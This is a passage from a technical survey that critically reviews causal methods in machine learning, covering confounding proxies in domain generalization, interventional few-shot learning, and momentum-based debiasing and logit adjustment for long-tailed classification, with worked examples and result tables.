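The noise terms are independent with variance 1. Half the training data come from a district with U = 0 and half from one with U = 4. Within each district, an extra hour of tutoring raises the score by one point. In the pooled data, the slope is −0.6, because the district with more tutoring has lower scores.

Suppose someone applies the model in a third district, where U = 8. The proxy W in the table is a survey measure of hardship, equal to U plus independent noise with variance 1.

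| Predictor | Mean squared error at U = 8 |
|---|---|
| True effect of tutoring, with a constant fitted to the pooled data | 145 |
| Least squares on X | 9.3 |
| Least squares on X and the proxy W | 4.4 |
| Least squares on X and U | 1 |

As in the anchor regression example, the true effect predicts badly when the confounder shifts. The misleading slope of −0.6 does better because high values of X also indicate hardship. The proxy W has no effect on test scores, but including it halves the error. P(Y | X, U) is the same in every district, and the more accurately W measures U, the closer P(Y | X, W) is to being stable too.

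A summary of the new environment can also serve as a proxy. In this example, a district's average hours of tutoring equal U, so adding that average to the inputs would reduce the error to 1 without any test scores from the new district. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, models given such summaries learned the correct direction of the relation, but a direct proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further. IRM, risk extrapolation and a method that minimises the worst group's loss all learned the wrong direction.

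They support the argument with a formula for mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Φ stands for the features a model extracts, Ŷ for its prediction and E for the environment, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ)] + ½[I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y)] − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is the information that the features carry about the label within environments. The first bracket is label shift minus concept shift, and the second is the overall shift in the features minus their shift among cases with the same label. The last term is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. The formula holds because each bracket equals I(Φ; Y) − I(Φ; Y | E).

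Reddy and colleagues argue that the brackets vanish if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and one of X and Y causes the other, and that models should then learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. But the brackets do not vanish in general. Suppose there are two equally common environments, the confounder has a different value in each, and X and Y each match it 90% of the time. If X has only a negligible effect on Y, it provides almost no information about Y within an environment, but across environments X and Y agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits of information. The case for proxies does not depend on the brackets vanishing.

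Proxies help only if their relation to the confounder is stable, and adding a variable can open a path between the environment and the label, as in the electrocardiogram simulations described earlier. Reddy and colleagues say that no finite set of proxies can fully remove the ambiguity.

Their evidence that hidden confounding is responsible in the real datasets is weaker than the illustration. They find that the distributions of features and labels, and the relations between them, differ across environments. A change in the label's mechanism could contribute to the same pattern, for example if states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Their estimates of concept shift are about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, although mutual information with a yes-or-no label can't exceed 1 bit. They asked the language model GPT-4o for examples of possible confounders.

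The accuracies support the narrower conclusion that enforcing invariance did not help on these datasets. In results Reddy and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, an ordinary neural network reached 80.9% accuracy in new environments, while IRM reached 65.5%.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

If a spurious feature still helps in a benchmark's test environment, any method that ignores it will score worse. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most widely used benchmarks have this flaw. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark avoids the flaw when the correlation between the non-causal features and the label reverses in the new environment, or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

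Machlanski and colleagues' equation shows why. If a model gives the non-causal features a fraction w of their best training weight, its error is 1 + (s − w)²B. In training, where s = 1, the error falls as w rises from 0 to 1. If s is zero or negative in the new environment, the error there rises over the same range, so the models that do best in training do worst after the shift. If s is 0.9, the error falls until w reaches 0.9 and then rises only slightly, so relying on the non-causal features helps in both environments.

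To test whether a shift exposes harmful reliance on spurious features, researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy in the new environment against its accuracy in the training environment. If the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line, the shift does not expose such reliance. Salaudeen and colleagues find this pattern in most leading benchmarks. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks.

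This argument weakens the case for rejecting causal methods based on these benchmarks. But many of the benchmarks record real changes of place, time or population, so the rising lines may also be evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon. Testing only on datasets with a reversal would show whether a causal method works when one is needed, but not how often one is needed.

Average accuracy can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for such groups and found some that contained more than half of the test set. A search like this may turn up some groups by chance, but the examples within the groups resembled one another in meaning, which makes chance a less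 likely explanation. The finding suggests that harmful correlations are more common than the averages imply, although a user who cares about average accuracy would still choose the model that does best overall.

Specialised methods do not always help much, even when a shift is harmful. In tests on clinical data with artificial shifts, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that these methods clearly beat ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. ERM then did worse than chance, but the specialised methods still did far worse than a model trained without the spurious signal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that IRM's advantage over ERM on a version of Colored MNIST fell from 3 points with 500 training examples to 1 point with 2,000.

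### A gain from causal guidance on census data

None of these studies includes a real dataset on which using only the causes clearly beat using all the features. The closest result is in *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which used causal information to construct features without discarding any. *CAFE* tested this method on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks from the American census survey that also supplied Nastl and Hardt's income data.

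CAFE first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three reinforcement-learning agents then choose groups of features and combine or transform them, for example by multiplying two columns. The agents receive a larger reward for improvements that use likely causes, but they can still use every feature, and CAFE keeps or drops each combination based on its accuracy on held-out training data. The comparison method, GRFG, also uses several agents but no causal graph. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, before and after each shift.

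| Shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE had the highest score after all three shifts. In the two geographic tests, it lost about a point or less in California and gained 5 and 10 points elsewhere. This is good evidence that the whole method helps on these splits, but weaker evidence that the causal graph is the reason. GRFG did worse than the untouched features after every shift, so it is a weak baseline. A better control would give CAFE a random grouping of the features on the same Folktables splits. Malarkkan and colleagues tried random groupings on other datasets, where causal groupings scored 5 to 12% higher, but those comparisons did not test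 new environments.

In simulated data, CAFE's advantage over GRFG was 4.3% with one true cause hidden and 1.2% with three hidden. The advantage disappeared when the label's mechanism changed greatly.

### What evidence would decide the question?

Nastl and Hardt accept that the theorem is correct and that causal methods may succeed on other data. They object to assuming that the theorem's conditions hold, and they want proponents to produce real datasets where the methods work. They compare the problem to class-size reductions, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Machlanski and colleagues concede that non-causal features can be stable across the environments a user cares about, and that causal theory does not reduce to a rule for selecting features. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that ERM often has the best accuracy on existing benchmarks.

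Nastl and Hardt also suggest why ordinary training does well. If one environment is a positive reweighting of another, they argue, the most accurate classifier is the same in both. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as in covariate shift, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. A flexible model with plenty of data can come close to that classifier, and discarding informative features would then make the model less accurate.

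A decisive dataset would need measurements of all the important direct causes of the label, and evidence from outside the prediction task that the label's mechanism stayed the same. At least one strong non-causal correlation would also have to reverse for reasons unrelated to the study. Nastl and Hardt suggest using hospital data to predict deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital. Hospitals may treat pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, which can make asthma look protective in hospital records. This correlation could reverse among people who don't receive that care. They also suggest predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system.

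If models with all the features still predicted better on such data, the theorem would have little practical value for choosing inputs. If causal models predicted better, the next step would be to collect data from many environments, without first checking for a reversal, and count how often causal models do better. Recording a suspected confounder in some of those environments would also test Reddy and colleagues' explanation. If hidden confounding is responsible, the relation between features and label should become stable once the model includes the confounder, whereas a changed mechanism would leave it unstable.

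## How has causal reasoning been used in few-shot learning?

In few-shot learning, a model has to recognise new classes after training on only a handful of examples, whereas the census and hospital models discussed above learned from thousands of records. A K-way N-shot task has a support set of N labelled images from each of K classes, and a query set of other images from the same classes for the model to label. The support set of a 5-way 1-shot task has five images.

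Most methods start from a backbone, a network pretrained on many images of other classes. The backbone turns each image into a list of features x. Fine-tuning then fits a simple classifier to the features of the support images. Meta-learning adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on many small tasks made from the pretraining images.

A handful of images can easily contain misleading patterns. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, describe a task in which most of the dogs in the support set stand on yellow grass, so the classifier labels lions on yellow grass as dogs. A stronger backbone can apparently make this worse. The 28-layer WRN-28-10 was more accurate on average than the 10-layer ResNet-10, but less accurate on queries unlike the support set. Yue and colleagues suggest that the stronger network represents familiar features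 such as grass more robustly than the features of the new animals.

The evidence for this paradox is limited. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) objected that the comparison has no error bars, and with SIB, a meta-learning method, the larger backbone did better on hard queries too. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues also found in *MetaCoCo* (2024) that deeper backbones sometimes lowered accuracy on images with varied backgrounds.

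### Pretrained knowledge as a confounder

Yue and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph of four variables. D is the pretrained knowledge, meaning the pretraining data and the network trained on them. X is the image's features, C is a description of those features in terms of D, and Y is the predicted label. The arrows are D → X, D → C, X → C, X → Y and C → Y. D is then a confounder, because the path X ← D → C → Y connects the features to the label. The proposed remedy is a backdoor adjustment over D:

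P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | X = x, D = d, C = g(x, d)) P(D = d).

Using this formula requires dividing pretrained knowledge into separate values d. Yue and colleagues do so in two ways and then combine them.

The feature-wise adjustment splits the features into n blocks of equal size. ResNet-10 produces 512 features, so eight blocks have 64 features each. Each block counts as one value of D, and

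P(Y | do(X = x)) = (1/n) Σ_i P(Y | [x]_i),

where [x]_i contains the features in block i, leaving out any whose absolute value is below 0.001. This is an average of n classifiers, each of which receives one block.

The class-wise adjustment treats each of the m pretraining classes as a value of D. If P(a_j | x) is the backbone's probability that the image belongs to pretraining class a_j, and x̄_j is the average feature vector of that class, then

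P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ P(Y | x ⊕ (1/m) Σ_j P(a_j | x) x̄_j),

where ⊕ joins two lists of numbers end to end. The exact formula would average m predictions, but the approximation moves the average inside the classifier. This leaves a single classifier, which receives the original features and a weighted mean of the pretraining classes. If the backbone considers a lion 70% tiger and 30% dog, the added numbers are 0.7 times the average tiger plus 0.3 times the average dog, all divided by m.

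The combined adjustment splits both lists into blocks and averages over the blocks:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i P(Y | [x]_i ⊕ (1/m) Σ_j [P(a_j | x) x̄_j]_i).

The table shows the percentage accuracy of three fine-tuned classifiers with a ResNet-10 backbone on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a standard 100-class dataset.

| Classifier | No adjustment | Feature-wise | Class-wise | Combined |
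|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56.3 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Cosine | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| Nearest class average | 55.9 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

The combined adjustment raised accuracy by an average of 3.58 points at 1 shot and 1.15 points at 5 shots across two datasets, two backbones and these three classifiers. It also improved all five of the meta-learning methods that Yue and colleagues tried. An independent reproduction, Weights & Biases' *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, found gains of about 0.9 points for SIB and 6 to 7 points for another method, MTL, although its unadjusted MTL model was 3 to 5 points worse than the published one. Training took about five times as long with the adjustment.

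If the adjustment works by stopping the classifier from using grass, the classifier should rely more on the animal. Yue and colleagues checked this with Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They measured the share of the marked area that fell inside a box around the object. For the fine-tuned classifiers, this share rose by only about 0.9 percentage points on average, from roughly 28% to 29%.

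Larger gains in accuracy also didn't come with larger gains in attention to the object. The gain in accuracy was three times as large at 1 shot as at 5 shots, but the gain in attention was slightly smaller at 1 shot (0.8 points) than at 5 shots (1.0). Among the fine-tuned classifiers, the nearest-average classifier in the table improved most in accuracy, by 6.4 points, but its attention to the object rose by only 0.16 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably comes from something other than increased attention to the object.

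### Are blocks of features values of a confounder?

In the earlier example of cows and grass, backdoor adjustment compared photographs from the same setting. Neither feature blocks nor pretraining classes divide the images into groups that can be compared in this way, because every image has all eight blocks and a probability for each class.

Pretrained knowledge also doesn't vary within a task. A confounder creates a correlation by varying across cases, but all the images in a task go through the same backbone. D therefore has only one value, the sum over D has only one term, and P(Y | do(X = x)) equals the ordinary P(Y | X = x). Treating D as a confounder in the usual sense would require data from many backbones and a reason why the choice of backbone affects an image's true label.

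Yue and colleagues argue that the problem disappears with enough training images, because P(Y | X) then approaches P(Y | do(X)). They point out that a 5-way classifier reaches 95% accuracy with 550 images per class but only 79% with five. A NeurIPS reviewer replied that if all the lions in a support set stand on grass, grass remains a useful signal no matter how many images there are. The cow example supports the reviewer's point, because even unlimited photographs from the same collection would not make P(cow | grass) equal to P(cow | do(grass)).

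The disagreement comes from treating sampling error and confounding as one problem. Sampling error occurs, for example, when four out of five photographs of dogs happen to show yellow grass, and more photographs will correct it. More photographs won't remove confounding, which occurs when dogs really do stand on yellow grass more often in the place where the photographs come from. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the paper solid but agreed that it needed to explain which kind of confounding the method can resolve.

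The feature-wise adjustment can still reduce reliance on grass if the grass features are concentrated in a few blocks. Suppose a lion stands on yellow grass and only one of the eight blocks responds to grass. That block's classifier gives "lion" a probability of 0.1, and the other seven give it 0.6. The average is (0.1 + 7 × 0.6) / 8, or about 0.54, so the prediction is correct. If grass affects every block, each classifier can learn the same misleading pattern, and averaging won't remove it. Another reviewer asked what prevents a real-world feature from being spread over several blocks. Nothing does, because the method divides the features by their position in the list.

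### Would an ordinary ensemble do as well?

The random subspace method, which averages classifiers that use different subsets of the features, dates to 1998 work on decision trees, according to *RaSE* (2020). *Few-shot Diagnosis of Chest x-rays Using an Ensemble of Random Discriminative Subspaces* (2023) applies a similar idea to few-shot learning without a causal graph, and attributes the benefit to redundant features that make a single classifier worse. *Diversity with Cooperation* (2019) averages whole networks instead, on the grounds that a classifier trained on so few images varies greatly with the choice of images and that averaging reduces this variance. Without meta-learning, its ensemble significantly outperformed the best few-shot methods of the time.

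Variance would also explain why the adjustment helps more at 1 shot than at 5. Yue and colleagues attribute that difference to stronger confounding when there are fewer images, so the pattern doesn't favour either account.

The nearest-average classifier scores each class by the squared distance between the query's features and the class's average features. This distance is a sum over features, so adding up the scores from eight blocks of features would rank the classes exactly as the undivided classifier does. The feature-wise adjustment instead converts each block's scores into probabilities before averaging, which limits the influence of any one block. If the code follows the formula, its 4.8-point gain must come from this limit or from leaving out features close to zero, neither of which depends on a confounder.

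Yue and colleagues do not compare their method with an ordinary ensemble. A fair test would use an ensemble with the same number of random blocks and the same amount of computation. After the approximation, the class-wise adjustment is a single classifier with additional inputs, so it needs a different control, such as adding the features of the most similar pretraining images.

### Tests with misleading backgrounds

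Misleading backgrounds can reduce the accuracy of few-shot classifiers. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) used a captioning model to list the objects and properties in each image. They then built tasks in which every support image of a class shares an attribute, such as water, that the other classes' support images lack. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, they measured the accuracy of ten methods on the worst class in each task. This accuracy was an average of 5.1 points lower than on random tasks when the query images lacked their own class's attribute. The drop was 13.3 points when the query images also had another class's attribute, and 15.1 when they were also chosen to have few other common attributes.

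The drop was generally larger at 5 shots than at 1 shot, partly because accuracy at 1 shot was already very low. The larger drop is still what one would expect if more examples of a consistent but misleading pattern reinforce that pattern.

Zhang and colleagues' MetaCoCo benchmark contains 175,637 images of 100 kinds of object in 155 contexts, such as a dog on grass or in snow. Zhang and colleagues used it to test Yue and colleagues' adjustment, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, on four meta-learning methods. The adjustment had improved all four in the original study.

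| Method | 1 shot | 1 shot, adjusted | 5 shots | 5 shots, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.1 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| MTL | 43.8 | 43.4 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Matching Networks | 43.7 | 44.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| SIB | 48.4 | 48.0 | 58.5 | 58.4 |

Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, but the average change was only −0.1 points and most differences were within the margins of error, so the adjustment did no clear harm. However, a method that removes the influence of misleading contexts should help most on a benchmark designed around them, and here its earlier advantage disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against the causal explanation of the original gains.

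### Similarity to examples as front-door adjustment

Lin and Lai (2022), in *Revisiting Few-Shot Learning from a Causal Perspective*, propose a different graph. Their confounder U is something unobserved, such as the background, which affects both the image X and the label Y. The image affects the label only through its representation Z. This is the graph for front-door adjustment, with Z as the mediator in the earlier formula:

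P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Lin and Lai argue that several successful methods already compute a version of this formula. Matching Networks, for example, label a query by a vote among the support images, weighted by each image's similarity to the query. Since a query has one representation z, the first sum has one term. The second sum runs over the support images, and Lin and Lai set each product P(y | x′, z) P(x′) equal to the label of x′ multiplied by the similarity between x′ and z. Prototypical Networks fit the same pattern, with the average of each class in place of individual images.

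Lin and Lai match the front-door formula to Matching Networks by defining the terms to fit. In the formula, P(x′) is how common an image is and cannot depend on the query, but the votes in Matching Networks depend almost entirely on the query. P(y | x′, z) is the probability of a label for an image x′ that has the representation z. But the network computes z from the image, so there are no data on one image with another image's representation.

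Lin and Lai hold that Matching Networks remove the effect of a confounder, while Yue and colleagues treat them as a confounded baseline, which the backdoor adjustment improved by an average of 1.34 points. Both papers cite good accuracy as support for their causal graphs, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, agree with Yue and colleagues that the pretraining data are a confounder. But they reject backdoor adjustment because it requires access to those data, which users of a pretrained model rarely have. They use front-door adjustment instead, with image patches as the mediator. Together with a second technique for features that were rare in pretraining, this improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%.

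### Models pretrained on images and text

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify an image without a support set by comparing it with the class names. In Lin and Lai's tests, it reached 60.3% accuracy this way on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The class-wise adjustment suits such models poorly because captions don't provide a fixed list of pretraining classes to average over.

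Lin and Lai extend their front-door reading to CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter, two methods for adapting CLIP with a few examples. They interpret the sum over z as a reason to use several representations of each image, so their method adds predictions from a second model, BLIP. With 16 examples per class, their method reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 65.3% for the best version of Tip-Adapter.

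Almost all of this gain comes from the second model, BLIP. Without it, their method reached 64.7%. BLIP also had a much larger image encoder than the CLIP they used, and when they gave CLIP a stronger encoder, the advantage over Tip-Adapter shrank from 7.6 to 2.2 points. On a dataset of aircraft, where BLIP alone was right only 5.5% of the time, the combination did worse than Tip-Adapter. One would expect these results from an ensemble of two models with different strengths. Lin and Lai did not test whether their method relies less on backgrounds. Zheng and colleagues left vision-language classifiers out of their comparison because the training and inference of those classifiers are so different.

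### Recombining independent noise

In *Few-shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) use a structural causal model more directly. They consider regression with plenty of labelled data from several source environments but only a few labelled examples from the target environment. They assume that the same structural equations hold in every environment, while the distributions of the noise terms may differ. Solving the equations gives all observed variables, including the label, as a function of the noise S, (X, Y) = f(S).

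Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate f from the source data with nonlinear independent component analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that vary independently. It does this by training a network to recognise which environment each example came from.
2. Apply the inverse of f to the target examples to recover their noise terms, then form every combination of the recovered values.
3. Put the combinations through f to create new examples, and train a predictor on them.

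Suppose that X = S1 and Y = X + S2, and the target data consist of two points, (1, 3) and (4, 5). Their noise terms (S1, S2) are (1, 2) and (4, 1). Because the noise terms are independent, the pairs (1, 1) and (4, 2) could also have occurred, and they give the new points (1, 2) and (4, 6). The point (4, 6) is the counterfactual version of (1, 3) with X changed to 4. With four variables, six examples give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

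The new points are less informative than 1,296 real observations because they reuse the same six values of each noise term. But Teshima and colleagues prove that if f is exactly right, the average loss over all the combinations has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the expected loss in the target environment. A second theorem bounds the loss when f is only an estimate, and the bound gets worse as the error in f grows.

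This approach allows P(Y | X) to change between environments, because the noise in Y can have a different distribution in each. It needs only f, not the causal graph. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that f is invertible, and that the source environments are numerous and varied enough to identify f. It also assumes that the equations are the same in every environment, which would be false if, for example, hospitals had different treatment policies. A few target examples are not enough to test this, so users have to rely on subject knowledge.

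Teshima and colleagues tested the method on petrol consumption in 18 countries over 19 years, predicting consumption per car from income, price and the number of cars per person. They took each country in turn as the target and trained on six years of its data. The method had the lowest error of the ten they compared in 10 of the 18 countries, and it beat training on the six target years alone in 12. For the United States, the method's error was about two thirds lower than that of training on those six years alone, whereas simply adding the other countries' data more than doubled the error.

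Some of the other improvements were much smaller than their standard errors, and the method did worse than training on the six points alone in Ireland and Italy, where Teshima and colleagues suspect that f differs. The experiment was small and ignored the order of the years, but the causal assumption determines which new examples the method creates, and a failure of that assumption can show up as a larger error.

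## How has causal reasoning been used in long-tailed classification?

In long-tailed data, a few "head" classes have many examples and the rest, the "tail" classes, have few, whereas few-shot tasks give every class the same small number. A wildlife camera, for example, might record thousands of deer but only five lynxes. ImageNet-LT, a standard benchmark, has about 116,000 training images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images per class. Its test set is balanced, so a classifier can't score well by recognising only common objects.

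Moving from a long-tailed training set to a balanced test set is a label shift, in which P(y) changes from very uneven to uniform while P(x | y) is supposed to stay the same. Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, trained an ordinary network on ImageNet-LT. Its accuracy was 66.1% on classes with more than 100 training images but only 8.9% on classes with fewer than 20. Showing the network rare classes more often helps, but the network may then overfit their few images and underfit the common classes.

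### Momentum as a common cause

Tang and colleagues attribute the bias towards head classes to momentum, a standard part of the algorithm that trains the network. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient g_t of the loss on a small batch of images and updates the parameters θ:

v_t = μ v_{t−1} + g_t, θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η v_t,

where η is the learning rate. With μ = 0.9, an update includes 0.9 times the previous gradient, 0.81 times the one before that, and so on, which smooths out the differences between batches.

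Suppose images of a head class produce the gradient (1, 1) and images of a tail class produce (−1, 1). With 50 images of each, the average gradient is (0, 1), which favours neither class. With 99 head images and one tail image, it is (0.98, 1), almost the same as the head class's gradient. Tang and colleagues argue that momentum accumulates in this direction until the network gives every image features that resemble those of the head classes.

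One causal graph for long-tailed classification has four variables: the optimizer's momentum M, the features X, the part D of the features that lies along a "head direction", and the prediction Y. The arrows are M → X, M → D, X → D, X → Y and D → Y. Momentum is a confounder because it affects both the features and, through D, the prediction (X ← M → D → Y). The path X → D → Y can be useful. For example, an image that resembles televisions and sofas is more likely to show a remote control than a car.

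To estimate the head direction, the method keeps a running average of the features during training:

x̄_t = μ x̄_{t−1} + x_t, d̂ = x̄_T / ‖x̄_T‖.

Most training images come from head classes, so this average points towards their features. The method doesn't need to know how many images each class has. Any feature vector x then splits into x = ẍ + d, where d = ‖x‖ cos(x, d̂) d̂ lies along the head direction and ẍ is perpendicular to it.

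### Training with normalised scores

The first step of the method is a backdoor adjustment over momentum:

P(Y = i | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(Y = i | x, m) P(m) = Σ_m P(Y = i, x | m) P(m) / P(x | m).

Momentum has infinitely many possible values, and each one occurs with only one training example, so nobody can compute this sum. Tang and colleagues replace it with an average over K blocks of features. In place of the division by P(x | m), they divide by the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The score for class i becomes

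z_i = (τ/K) Σ_k (w_i^k · x^k) / [(‖w_i^k‖ + γ) ‖x^k‖],

where w_i^k contains the classifier's weights for class i in block k, τ sets the scale of the scores and γ is a small constant. On ImageNet-LT, K = 2, τ = 16 and γ = 1/32.

Little of this formula follows from the backdoor adjustment. With K = 1 and γ = 0, it is the cosine classifier, which already existed. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (2020) objected that the blocks had nothing to do with the theory and that γ was the only other novelty, but later accepted the reply about the blocks. The new formula beat the cosine classifier on ImageNet-LT by only 0.3 points when both used one block and 0.5 points when both used two. Another problem is that momentum, like pretrained knowledge in few-shot learning, doesn't vary among the images that a trained network classifies.

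### Subtracting the head component

The second step changes how the trained network makes predictions. It compares the score for an image with the score for an empty input that has the same head component, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. The difference is the total direct effect, or TDE:

TDE_i = (τ/K) Σ_k [ (w_i^k · x^k) / ((‖w_i^k‖ + γ) ‖x^k‖) − α cos(x^k, d̂^k) (w_i^k · d̂^k) / (‖w_i^k‖ + γ) ].

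The parameter α controls how much the method subtracts. In an example with K = τ = 1 and γ = 0, "dog" is the head class and "wolf" is the tail class. The head direction is (1, 0), the weights are (1, 0) for dog and (0.8, 0.6) for wolf, and a photograph of a wolf has the features (0.96, 0.28). All these vectors have length 1.

Without subtraction, the photograph scores 0.96 for dog and 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936 for wolf, so the network wrongly answers "dog". The empty input with the same head component scores 0.96 for dog and 0.768 for wolf. Subtracting these scores leaves 0 for dog and 0.168 for wolf, so the network answers "wolf". The table also includes a photograph of a dog with the features (0.96, −0.28).

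| α | Wolf photograph: dog score, wolf score | Dog photograph: dog score, wolf score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.936 (wrong) | 0.96, 0.6 (right) |
| 1 | 0, 0.168 (right) | 0, −0.168 (right) |
| 3 | −1.92, −1.368 (right) | −1.92, −1.704 (wrong) |

Both answers are right for any α between 0.125 and 1.875. At α = 1, the head component cancels out of the scores. Above 1, resembling the head direction lowers a class's score.

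Only α = 1 matches the definition of a total direct effect, but Tang and colleagues used 1.5 for some datasets and 3 for ImageNet-LT. In practice, raising α trades accuracy on common classes for accuracy on rare ones. On the ImageNet-LT validation set, raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 increased accuracy on the rarest classes from 29.4% to 36.0% and reduced accuracy on the most common from 66.2% to 62.5%. That validation set was balanced, so the method used information about the test distribution, even though it didn't use class counts.

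### Results by class frequency

The table shows percentage accuracy on the ImageNet-LT test set. The strongest earlier method trains the features on the original data and then adjusts the classifier on balanced data.

| Method | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Strongest earlier method | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
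| Cosine classifier | 67.3 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| Cosine classifier with subtraction | 61.8 | 47.1 | 30.4 | 50.5 |
| First step only | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Both steps | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |

The two steps contribute about equally to overall accuracy. Normalised training helps all three groups of classes. The subtraction accounts for 16.9 of the 22.7 points gained on the rarest classes, but it lowers accuracy on the most common classes by 5.2 points. The subtraction works almost as well with the ordinary cosine classifier.

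On LVIS, a dataset for outlining objects from 1,230 categories, the measure is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Method | Frequent | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.2 | 23.0 | 2.5 | 22.6 |
| First step only | 30.9 | 26.1 | 11.4 | 25.7 |
| Both steps | 30.3 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 28.4 |

This result required excluding "background", the class for regions that contain no object of interest, from the subtraction. When the method applied the subtraction to background as well, the overall score fell to 23.4, below that of the first step alone. Background presumably dominates the test images as much as the training images, so the network's preference for it needs no correction.

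The subtraction also improves accuracy more when the imbalance is greater. On CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small images from 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 40.5% to 44.1% when the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, but only from 58.9% to 59.6% when the ratio was 10. On the ten-class version, CIFAR-10-LT, the gains were 8.9 points at a ratio of 100 and 1.7 points at a ratio of 10.

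### Would the bias remain without momentum?

If momentum causes the bias, training without momentum should remove it. Tang and colleagues compared different values of the momentum coefficient μ with a baseline of 0.98 and found that accuracy changed most on rare classes. This suggests that momentum affects rare classes, but changes relative to the baseline don't show how much bias would remain at μ = 0.

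Their own example suggests that most of it would remain. The average gradient is (0.98, 1) for any μ because 99% of the images belong to one class. If the gradient stayed constant, a momentum of 0.9 would eventually make each step ten times as long without changing its direction, as a higher learning rate would.

Even perfect training would produce a bias toward common classes. Suppose the training data has 100 dogs for every wolf, and a blurred photograph fits both classes equally well. The correct probability of a dog is then 100/101, or about 99%, so an accurate model of the training data will predict "dog" whichever algorithm trained it. On a balanced test set the correct probability is 50%, so the label shift is enough to explain this bias.

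*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) provides indirect evidence from networks trained on long-tailed CIFAR data with either standard momentum or Adam. With standard momentum, common classes had longer weight vectors, as Tang and colleagues also observed. With Adam, this pattern disappeared or reversed, yet the average error across classes was about the same. Adam also uses a running average of gradients, so the experiment did not test training without momentum, but it shows that the error does not depend on common classes having longer weight vectors.

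### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues correct for class frequency directly, without a causal graph. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class under balanced classes is proportional to P(y | x) / P(y). This is the same correction as for the medical test in a clinic with a new prevalence, except that here the new prevalence is equal for all classes. A network's raw scores f_y(x), or logits, are logarithms of its probabilities up to a constant, so the corrected prediction is

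argmax over y of f_y(x) − τ log π_y,

where π_y is the share of training images in class y. Here τ is not the scale in the TDE formula. It should be 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate, but they often aren't, so users may need to tune it. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a wolf, after training on 100 dogs per wolf. Dividing by the frequencies gives a ratio of 0.9/100 to 0.1/1, so the corrected probability of a wolf is about 92%. Another version adds τ log π_y to the scores during training and leaves it out at test time.

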